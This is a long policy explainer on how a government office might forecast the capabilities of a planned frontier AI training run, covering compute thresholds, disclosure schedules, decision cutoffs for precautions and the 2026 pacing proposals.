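# Government forecasts of what a planned frontier AI training run will produce

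## Why a government would forecast a model before it is trained

A government forecast of a training run is a public office's prediction of what an AI model will be able to do, made before the developer starts training it. The idea comes from AI regulation. Some rules apply to a model because of its abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and nobody can measure those abilities until the model exists. A forecast would give officials a basis for acting before then. As of December 2026, no government has announced that it makes such forecasts for individual runs, and very few people have proposed that one should.

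A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. A large language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and the run changes them a little at a time until the model does its task well. The largest runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A run's size is usually measured by its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

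In the example run, a developer intends to use 100,000 chips for 90 days to train a single model with 10^12 parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens, the word fragments in which language models take in and produce text. Training compute comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The training plan is the compute, data, architecture, later training and dates that the developer intends before the run starts. The forecasting body is the public office that uses this plan to predict the result, and its prediction is the official forecast. The developer's forecast is the prediction the company makes for itself.

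The run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this on text that the developer has held back. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all the tokens in that text. Lower is better. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14 percent, and a loss of 1.8 means about 17 percent.

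A model's loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and compute, and researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to the decline. This regularity makes a forecast conceivable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explained that regulators can use it to "approximately predict what kind of advance a new model will be" from the inputs alone.

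Officials, though, care about capability thresholds rather than loss. These are levels of ability, in cyberattack or biology for instance, at which a duty or precaution applies. A model's abilities also depend on post-training, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks, turning a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent.

### The timing problem

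A legislator who wants a duty to cover dangerous models can base it on what a model can do or on how much compute was used to train it. Capability is the more direct choice, as Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conceded in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He wrote that governments fall back on compute because they often learn what a system can do only after it has finished training, or even after people have started using it.

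The delay matters even if the developer never releases the model. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes how a company might build a dangerous model by accident, discover the danger in its own tests and decide against release. The model would still be on the company's servers, where a thief could copy it or an employee could leak it. The essay cites as a precedent Meta's LLaMA, which leaked against the company's intentions. If the duty to secure a model begins only with the test result, the model will already exist and could be stolen before the duty applies.

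Governments also lose time to prepare. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described the response when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that were markedly better at carrying out cyberattacks. The White House formed a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to a hastily arranged meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. According to the same account, officials had had more than a year of warning that models were approaching this level, but these general warnings did not get the government ready. A forecast that named a run, a date and an ability might have been harder to put off, though officials might have ignored that too.

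A government can apply a compute threshold before training starts, because a developer has to plan and budget for its compute and so knows the figure in advance. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The example run would use thirty times the European threshold and three times the former American one, which an official could quickly establish from the training plan.

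The official could not establish whether the model will be good at biology. Two runs of 3 × 10^26 FLOP can produce quite different models if one developer has better methods or has included biological sequence data in the training data. Methods also improve every year, which raises algorithmic efficiency, so a model trained with a fixed threshold's worth of compute becomes more capable over time. Drafters of legislation know this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that a 2025 bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

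Caputo also argued that a count of pretraining operations may miss the source of the large gains developers had begun to get from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Caputo was writing in early 2025, amid reports, already disputed, that the latest big pretraining runs had disappointed their developers. The argument doesn't depend on those reports. If post-training adds ability, a threshold that mainly reflects pretraining will underestimate that ability, whether or not further pretraining still improves models.

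An official forecast is meant to be available as early as the compute trigger and to be as relevant as the capability trigger. The forecasting body would start from the same compute figure, also consider the data, the architecture and the post-training plans, and estimate which capability thresholds the model will reach. Forecasters can predict a model's loss much more reliably than its dangerous abilities.

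### Why the developer's forecast is usually the only one

Developers make forecasts, and according to Caputo, they have predicted the returns to scale well enough to invest enormous sums based on those predictions. Some safety policies also call for forecasts. In the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy on the website of the evaluation non-profit METR, the developer promises to work out scaling laws "to forecast how much training compute our models would need" to exceed its thresholds.

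Outsiders are badly placed to do the same. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, with a cutoff in August 2026. Of 27 closed systems (those whose makers keep the parameters private), 19 had no figure for training compute, not even an estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. A forecaster who wanted to relate compute to METR's "time horizon" (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) would have had only seven systems with values for both. None of the 35 open-weight systems in the audit, whose parameters anyone can download, had a time horizon. Costa concluded that forecasting is still possible, but that a dated forecast depends heavily on which measurements the forecaster combines and how.

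Seven data points are a weak basis for fitting a curve, and an even weaker one for predicting next year's model. The developer, by contrast, has records of every run it has done.

A developer has a stake in its own forecast, because predicting that the model will stay below a threshold can spare the company the cost of precautions. Nobody outside the company can check the forecast until the run is over. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, a proposal from June 2026, the economist Jason Abaluck argued that companies do not bear the full cost to society if things go wrong, and so have too little incentive to reduce the gravest risks. A forecast can be biased without any dishonesty, since several curves will often fit the same small runs about equally well, and a team under commercial pressure has a reason to prefer the one that lets it continue.

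One response is to leave the forecast with the developer and make the developer defend it. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including those they use to forecast future models. In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they concluded that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but cannot establish an upper limit on its abilities or reliably forecast what later models will do.

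If Barnett and Thiergart are right, official forecasts have the same problem, because a forecasting body would have to calibrate its predictions on tests of earlier models, which they distrust. But that is no reason to prefer the developer's number, since the developer calibrates on the same sort of test. A reviewer can find holes in the developer's reasoning, and one who also has an independent estimate can notice when the reasoning looks fine but the answer is still far from what the plan would lead one to expect.

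### What people have proposed

In the earliest proposal in this area, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone wrote that the British government "cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming". Three leading AI companies had just promised it early access to their models, but OpenAI had recently released GPT-4 without disclosing its compute or design, which developers used to publish routinely. After interviewing think-tank researchers, British officials and staff at the companies, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a modest, voluntary pilot in which developers would send "training run reports" to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence.

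A developer would send the first report before training, ideally at least a month ahead, and fuller versions during training, before release (again with a month's notice) and after release. Each report would cover capabilities and compute. On capabilities, the developer would describe the model's intended uses, its expected benchmark performance, and the results of any evaluations so far, including those for dangerous abilities. On compute, it would give the number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, the networking between them, and the location and provider of the hardware. A team of one policy manager and two subject-matter experts, perhaps on loan from other bodies, would receive the reports.

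Mulani and Whittlestone said that access to the finished model could not replace the reports, partly because the reports would let the government learn things before training ended. Compute figures in particular would give policymakers the context they need "to forecast future model capabilities". This is close to an official forecast, but the figures would inform a general picture of where AI was heading, and the developer would still supply the expected performance of the particular model. Mulani and Whittlestone also recognized that companies may avoid running evaluations that could turn up something bad if they fear how the government will use the reports. They suggested assurances about how officials could use the information, possibly with protection from liability. The same worry applies to forecasts, because a developer has a reason to predict low if its prediction can trigger a duty.

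In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, and to share more detailed information with governments than they could make public. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists what a company should disclose before a training run begins, including the start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the pretraining data, and the expected capability level, with a statement of whether the model will approach any risk threshold.

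Belfield's main idea is to check a training run's duration, compute, dataset size and resulting capability against one another. Scaling laws imply that these should be in some proportion to each other. If they are, others can be more confident that each is accurate, and if not, officials have reason to ask further questions.

The figures for the example run pass such a check. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each of the 100,000 chips has to average roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second to reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 40 percent of the 16-bit peak of an Nvidia H100, a chip that developers bought in large numbers from 2023 onward, and is ordinary for a large run. The total can also be calculated from model size and data. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 10^12 parameters and 5 × 10^13 tokens also give 3 × 10^26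 FLOP. If the developer had written 30 days instead of 90, each chip would have had to run faster than the H100's 16-bit peak. There might be an innocent explanation, such as newer chips or lower-precision arithmetic, but an official would have good reason to ask for it.

Capability has no equation of this kind. Suppose the developer declares that its model will reach no capability threshold in cyberattack, but its previous model, with a tenth of the compute, fell just short of one. The declaration looks wrong only to someone who already has a rough idea of what ten times the compute does to cyber ability, and that idea is a forecast. So the part of Belfield's check that matters most for safety seems to require the government to make its own prediction, even if Belfield does not propose that it publish one or give it legal force. Belfield also accepts that scaling laws are not an exact science,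 and wants companies to explain how they would watch for surprises during the run.

Belfield argued that reporting would not be much of a burden because a company planning such an expensive run already has the information. The harder objection is that competitors could learn a good deal about costs and release plans from the dates, compute and expected performance, so Belfield would reserve some of the detail for governments. The earlier paper had sketched how the system might develop. Developers would first give notice of a planned run, then provide a risk assessment with evidence of expected capabilities, and eventually need approval before starting the run, as regulators already require for rocket launches. In that scheme, too, the developer supplies the prediction and outside assessors comment on it.

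Abaluck's proposal is the clearest example of a public body making the forecasts itself. A government agency or its contractor would build a set of AI forecasting systems and give them read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would independently estimate the probability of specified events if current and planned research went ahead. If the probabilities rose too high, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing further development until the estimates fell. Developers above a certain size would need authorization for training runs whose forecast risk exceeded a limit.

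Abaluck mainly wanted the probability of carefully specified disasters, which is a different quantity from the one in an official forecast. In the worked example, OpenAI releases a future "GPT-7" before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, and the forecasting systems estimate the chance that access to the model will contribute substantially to a biological incident with at least a million deaths by June 2029. Such events are too rare to show whether the systems forecast well, so Abaluck would also have them predict frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and would compare their record with that of human forecasters before anyone relied on them. Those practice questions are the part of the proposal closest to forecasting what a planned run will produce.

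Abaluck admitted that the systems are not ready. On public forecasting questions, the best language models of 2025 and 2026 were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. No one has tested whether inside access would close the gap. Abaluck also did not specify how much risk should trigger a pause, but said that a chance of extinction above 10 percent within a year would call for immediate action.

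Few other proposals call for such forecasts. As reported, none of the following US proposals would have officials predict a particular model's capabilities from its training plan. Congress Docket's *S. 2938* describes a Senate bill that would set up a Department of Energy program to test and evaluate advanced AI. A House bill of September 2026 would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026), published in August, covers another bill, which would give federal evaluators a better view of how well models can do AI research by themselves. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model law in 2025 that would require developers to get an independent auditor's validation before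 receiving a deployment permit.

### What public institutes do instead

Some of the public institutes that test models also publish trends. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems. It found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024, and that the length of cyber task a model could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months.

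The UK AI Security Institute declined to extend that line into the future. Its staff wrote that the report "should not be read as a forecast", and officials repeated in the UK government's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that it was "not a prediction about the future". The caution was sensible, because in 2026 the institute reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. A trend also describes the best models of a given month, whoever made them, so it doesn't account for whether one company is about to use three times the compute of its last run or has changed its data.

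The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. IFP sorted CAISI's assigned work into bringing expertise into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring the field, and passing on the findings. IFP argued that the government "needs clarity on future model capabilities", and the monitoring is partly meant to show policymakers what is coming, but the monitoring work that IFP costed is testing, research on foreign AI and help for intelligence agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts how the Commerce Department decided in 2026 to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, apparently days after CAISI had tested the model in question. Even the test results seem to have had little influence on the decision, and a forecast, which is less certain, could easily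 have as little.

A newer American process can begin before a model is released. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models, and has the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also ask whether a model still "under development" would qualify. Under that wording, the government could become involved before a training run has finished, since a developer could hand over a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. But benchmarks can only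 be run on a model that already exists, and the order does not direct any agency to predict a model's abilities from its training plan.

Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out, and developers can decline to take part. When the administration finished the details in August, a White House official did not immediately tell Reuters what metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)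 criticized the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge which models meet it, with no outside party to catch errors. Somebody inside this classified process, or in an intelligence agency, may already make private estimates of what a company's next run will produce, but nothing on the public record shows this.

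## Choosing what the forecast is for

A forecasting body should know what officials will do with a forecast before it makes one. A rough forecast is good enough for a testing team deciding what to prepare for, but it is a poor reason to stop a company from starting a run. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats the ability to forecast risk as separate from the ability to restrain development. A government can get good at forecasting without claiming the power to restrain developers.

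### Four uses, from lightest to heaviest

The least demanding use of a forecast is to help people prepare. Officials tell model testers and network defenders what may be coming, without imposing a legal duty on anyone. If the example run may produce a model that can break into a company network by itself, testers can build harder tests while the run is still under way. If the forecast is half a year off or somewhat overstates the model's ability, only some staff time is wasted. The forecast does have to come early enough for the slowest preparation, which may take months for a new test and years for a power line. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small office tracking compute scaling laws could have foreseen AI's energy shortage years earlier. The plan for a single training run doesn't give years of warning, so a forecast of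 one run is more useful to testers than to grid planners. Because the forecast has no legal force, it also depends on people choosing to act on it. IFP's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends letting CAISI, the American testing center, advise senior officials directly.

Security requirements have to be in place before there is anything worth stealing. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls for developers to protect their whole development environment with measures "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Before a model is trained, those consequences can only be predicted. The forecast is only needed to choose among a few levels of protection, so it can be fairly coarse, but it should err on the high side because a company can't recall a stolen copy.

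The forecast also has to come months before training starts. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights (the trained values of the parameters) and to work on alignment (how well the model's behavior matches what its makers intend). No incident forced the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A developer that learned of a new security requirement three weeks before its start date might face a similar delay without having planned for it. IFP has recommended that defense and intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centers agree on guidelines for protecting weights, which suggests that officials don't yet have a settled set of security levels to choose from.

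A forecast that triggers legal duties, such as testing checkpoints during the run or bringing in an outside evaluator, has to withstand scrutiny by the developer's lawyers. Two officials given the same training plan should reach the same answer, and the developer needs the reasons in time to appeal before the run starts. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, came close to proposing such a duty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model. The model doesn't exist yet at that point, so part of the assessment has to be a forecast, although Amodei leaves the forecast to the company. Officials can reduce the consequences of a wrong forecast by making such duties provisional, so that they end if the finished model tests below the threshold.

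Deciding whether to permit or delay a run requires a more accurate forecast than any other use, and officials need it before the developer commits its chips to a schedule. Amodei would let the government use "a well-defined administrative process" to block internal training runs that present an unacceptable risk to the public. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) agreed that the government should have this power. But Lifland doubted that any process could avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature; an official forecast would be another such call.

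### How likely is likely enough

Whether to act on a forecast depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Suppose officials can impose a precaution before the run, and the finished model may or may not cross a capability threshold. If they impose it and the model stays below the threshold, they have wasted C. If they hold off and the model crosses, they lose L. Call the probability of a crossing p. On average, acting costs (1 − p)C in mistakes and holding off costs pL. Acting is the cheaper choice when

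pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

If missing a threshold crossing does four times as much harm as taking a needless precaution, officials should act when the forecast probability of a crossing is above 20 percent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cutoff is 50 percent.

L, which is easy to get wrong, is the harm that the precaution would have prevented minus the cost of the precaution itself. Delaying the example run by 30 days would leave 100,000 chips idle, which would cost about $144 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. One possible yardstick for the harm is the threshold in a confidential draft described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The draft would reserve blocking for models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

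Suppose that, if the model does cross the threshold, the delay removes a one-in-two chance of a $1 billion loss. It saves $500 million on average, or $356 million after subtracting its $144 million cost, so officials should impose it if the probability of a crossing is above 144/500, about 29 percent. If the delay removes only a one-in-ten chance of that loss, it saves $100 million, which is less than it costs, and officials shouldn't impose it even if they are certain of a crossing. If the possible loss is $10 billion and the delay removes a one-in-two chance of it, the cutoff falls to about 3 percent.

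Delaying a training run may reduce risk very little. Lifland reported modeling in which postponing pretraining by six weeks, while other research continued, delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The better argument for a delay like Anthropic's is that it gives people time for useful work, such as finishing the security work.

The forecasting body also has to do better than a blanket rule. If three of ten large runs will cross the threshold, with C equal to 1 and L equal to 4, taking precautions on all ten wastes 7, and taking none loses 12. A body that catches two of the three crossings and raises two false alarms loses 6, 4 from the missed crossing and 2 from the false alarms. That is only slightly better than taking precautions every time, and one more false alarm would make the two equal. Where C is low and crossings are common, officials may do just as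 well with a compute threshold.

The table applies the rule to the four uses, with assumed ratios of L to C.

| Use | When officials need the forecast | Accuracy needed | L ÷ C (assumed) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing testers and defenders | Six months or more before the model is finished | Right ability, right half-year | 49 | 2% |
| Setting security for the run | About three months before the start | Right level of protection out of a few | 19 | 5% |
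| Triggering legal duties | Before the start, with time for an appeal | Same answer from any two competent officials | 4 | 20% |
| Permitting or delaying the run | Before the developer commits its chips | Within perhaps ten percentage points near the cutoff | 1 | 50% |

Legislators or ministers should set the real ratios, because forecasters who also choose the cutoff will be tempted to shade the probability toward the outcome they want. The body would need hundreds of forecasts to show that events it gives a 2 percent chance happen about 2 percent of the time, but mistakes in that range waste little. For a decision to delay, accuracy matters most near the cutoff, and the decision is the same whether the true figure is 70 or 90 percent.

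### What to write down

Suppose the example run starts on March 1, 2027, pretraining ends on May 30, and two months of post-training follow. The forecasting body might write, "There is a 30 percent chance that by July 31, 2027, this model will complete at least half of the named set of network break-ins without human help, if the developer follows the training plan it submitted on December 1, 2026."

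That sentence has a quantity, a probability, a date and assumptions, and it would be much less useful without any one of them. The quantity has to be something testers can measure, such as success on a named set of break-ins with the tools, number of attempts and budget fixed by the body. Nobody could settle a forecast of "dangerous cyber ability". The probability has to be a number because "likely" can't be compared with a cutoff of 20 percent. The date matters because a developer can keep improving a model long after pretraining. The assumptions determine when the forecast lapses. If the developer adds 50 percent more compute, the body should make a new forecast and nobody should score the old one as a miss.

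With the ratios in the table, a forecast of 30 percent would be enough for officials to prepare defenders, raise security and apply the legal duties, but not to delay the run.

### Who makes the forecast

The forecasting body can make an official forecast from scratch, check the developer's forecast by repeating the calculation and varying the doubtful assumptions, or endorse the developer's forecast as reasonable. Endorsement means only that a competent forecaster could have arrived at the same forecast.

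A forecast from scratch is the most independent, because the developer's estimate can't influence the official one. It also gives officials estimates made the same way for every company. But it's expensive, and officials will know less than the developer about almost every input. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalled a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need for complicated trade-offs.

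Checking a developer's forecast takes fewer staff and uses the developer's better data. Outside reviewers already do something similar. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave reviewers extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Under Anthropic's framework, an outside evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its key claims. The same arrangement could work for forecasts, though a reviewer who starts from the developer's figure will probably end up near it.

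Endorsement is quick and gives the developer some certainty before it spends the money, but it is easy to exploit. Suppose competent forecasters would put the chance of a crossing anywhere from 10 to 40 percent, and a duty applies above 20 percent. The developer submits 10 percent, the body has to agree that this is reasonable, and the duty does not apply. The developer might later cite the endorsement in court as proof that it took care. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect companies from liability. Any endorsement should come with the same proviso.

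There is also a good case for making no forecast. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It then relies on tests of models that already exist. One of its optional safeguards would bar the agency from seeking penalties based on its own risk assessment, which would presumably also rule out acting on an official forecast.

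annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a fixed wait. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was not capable enough to be covered would pay a penalty.

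Rules like these are probably enough for decisions about release, because an agency that can test the finished model has little reason to act on an old prediction about it. A forecast is useful for what must happen before the model exists, mainly preparation, security and any decision about starting the run. For these purposes, if the agency can afford it, the best arrangement seems to be to complete an independent estimate before anyone opens the developer's, and then to check the developer's. Endorsing the developer's forecast is hard to defend wherever a low number saves the developer money.

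### The pacing proposals of late 2026

These choices became practical in the second half of 2026, when leading AI companies began to argue for "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

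On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) pointed out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki had not named anyone to judge whether a company had kept its commitment. They supported the idea anyway, provided a reasonable third party did the judging.

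A limit on the finished model requires someone to make a forecast, because the developer has to choose its chips, parameters and tokens months before it sees the final loss. It could watch the loss during the run and stop at the limit, but then it would have paid for a 90-day run and used only part of it. Developers also usually schedule the last part of a run to bring the loss down quickly, so a model that seemed well within the limit can reach it near the end. And if the limit includes abilities that appear only after post-training, watching the loss won't reveal them.

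Suppose the developer expects the example run to finish 0.02 above the limit, on the permitted side. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of crossing the limit is 16 percent with a standard error of 0.02 and 25 percent with a standard error of 0.03. Under the decision rule with a 20 percent cutoff, officials would accept the plan in the first case and ask for a smaller run in the second, although the central prediction is the same. A developer therefore has a reason to share data that would make the forecast more precise, at least when it expects to stay on the permitted side.

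It is less clear what a loss limit would prevent. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as loss falls, but added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Pachocki gives no date and no ability that anyone could test, so his prediction may justify general caution but could hardly trigger a legal duty. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

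The proposed power to block a training run would require a forecast of what the run will produce. Amodei's essay of November 30, which rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", also proposes making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The government could enforce that wait without a forecast, because testers can find out whether a finished model is significantly more capable.

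### Objections

Critics of pacing often raise regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to go public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation draws this accusation. Karpf's objection is strong against letting leading companies set the limits and predict their own compliance, but much weaker against a public body that makes its own forecast, and is arguably a reason to have such a body.

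But a public body can be captured too. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considered a different system, in which outside auditors judge a company's argument that its model is safe. Westover expected confusing evidence and commercial pressure to lead auditors to approve companies that carry on dangerously, and warned that auditors might favor some companies over others. Forecasters would face the same pressure, but testers can compare a forecast with the finished model within months, a protection the auditors lack. A body that always predicted low would build up an embarrassing record, as long as someone independent could see the results. Using one published method for every developer would make favoritism easier to spot.

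Westover also argued that stopping only when danger is close is like braking at the edge of a cliff, since the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. A forecast moves the decision earlier, but only by months, and it does nothing about thieves who steal a company's methods rather than its model. Against pausing, Westover listed the risk that it lasts too long and an adversary builds powerful AI first. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also says it is unclear whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, given that governments may regulate badly. Officials should include these risks in C. They are much harder to estimate than the cost of idle chips, and people who disagree about them will choose different cutoffs even if they accept the same forecast.

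Delays can also make later runs harder to predict. Larsen and colleagues thought the time gained by a limit was worth having, but warned that companies would go on finding better training methods while it held and could catch up very quickly once it was relaxed. A forecast made before a delay would therefore be out of date after it.

Finally, once a forecast can trigger a duty, developers will plan around it. A company facing a loss limit could put more effort into post-training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated from open-weight models that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues pointed out that a company could also train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z, which would make its measured loss on ordinary text infinite. An official would notice such a crude trick, but Larsen and colleagues expected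 subtler versions and thought auditors would have to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets to find them.

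## Getting the training plan from the developer

A forecasting body needs the training plan before the run starts, when only the developer has it. As of December 2026, no law in force makes a developer hand over enough of the plan for a useful forecast. The European Union's rules come closest, but they give officials little more than the expected compute. A body that wants more has to persuade developers to share it voluntarily or legislators to require it. Either way, it needs a precise list of questions.

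### A disclosure schedule

The table shows how the developer of the example run might fill in a schedule of eight fields on December 1, 2026, three months before the run starts. The entries for chips, dates, parameters and tokens match the example run, and the rest are illustrative.

| Field | Entry for the example run |
|---|---|
| Compute, by stage | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining, 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning |
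| Chips and dates | 100,000 chips at one named site, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second; pretraining from March 1 to May 30, 2027, then two months of post-training |
| Parameters and architecture | 10^12 parameters, all of them active on every token |
| Data size and mix | 5 × 10^13 tokens, four-fifths of them distinct; 25% code, 0.1% biological sequences, no text from earlier models |
| Small-run results | Final loss of ten runs between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP |
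| Planned reinforcement learning | 60% software tasks, 25% mathematics and science, 5% network security, 10% other |
| Expected test-time compute | Up to a million tokens per attempt, up to ten attempts per task |
| AI's share of the research | Research goes about twice as fast as it would without AI |

Compute is the best single predictor of pretraining loss, but the developer should report it by stage because an official can't tell from the total alone what kind of model to expect. The example run uses 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in total. A developer could reach the same total with 1.9 × 10^26 for pretraining and 1.8 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, and that model would probably be worse at predicting text than the example model but better at long tasks.

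Forecasters use the chips and dates to work out when the model could exist and to calculate the compute a second way. Without this information, the forecast has no date for the model, and officials have little chance of catching a false plan.

Architecture matters because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token, and the compute per token depends on these active parameters. If only a tenth of the example model's parameters were active, pretraining on the same data would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the cluster would finish in nine days. A forecaster who has only the total parameter count could therefore overestimate the compute by a factor of ten.

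The number of tokens can mislead in a similar way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe an unnamed model that its developer trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which were 61 billion tokens repeated 164 times. A model learns less from repeated text than from new text, so the forecaster also needs the number of distinct tokens. The mix of training data also matters for forecasting particular dangers. Belfield wants developers to disclose biological sequence data because it bears on whether the model could help with biological weapons. Without knowing the mix, a forecaster would give the same biology forecast for a run with such data and a run without it.

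The small-run results are probably more useful than any other field. Developers train a series of small models with their planned methods and fit a scaling law to the losses. The series shows how good the developer's current methods are, which nobody can work out from a compute figure. The ten runs in the table would together use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the main run, and a careful developer would do them anyway. Without these results, the forecasting body has to use published scaling laws, which other people fitted to different and usually older methods. The developer should hand over every run in the series, including those that went badly, because it could easily skew the fit by leaving out a few points.

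The reinforcement learning plan shapes a model's abilities roughly as the data mix shapes its knowledge. A model that practices breaking into networks will get better at it, and the amount of practice it will have can't be inferred from its pretraining loss. Developers often settle this stage late, so the body should accept ranges, since even a wide range is much more useful than no answer if it is honest. For example, a developer might report 4 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, with 2 to 10 percent devoted to network security.

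Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a problem. If a model succeeds at a given break-in on 10 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The forecasting body sets the number of attempts in its question. If it allows one attempt but the developer plans to sell a product that makes ten, a forecast that is accurate for the test will understate the danger.

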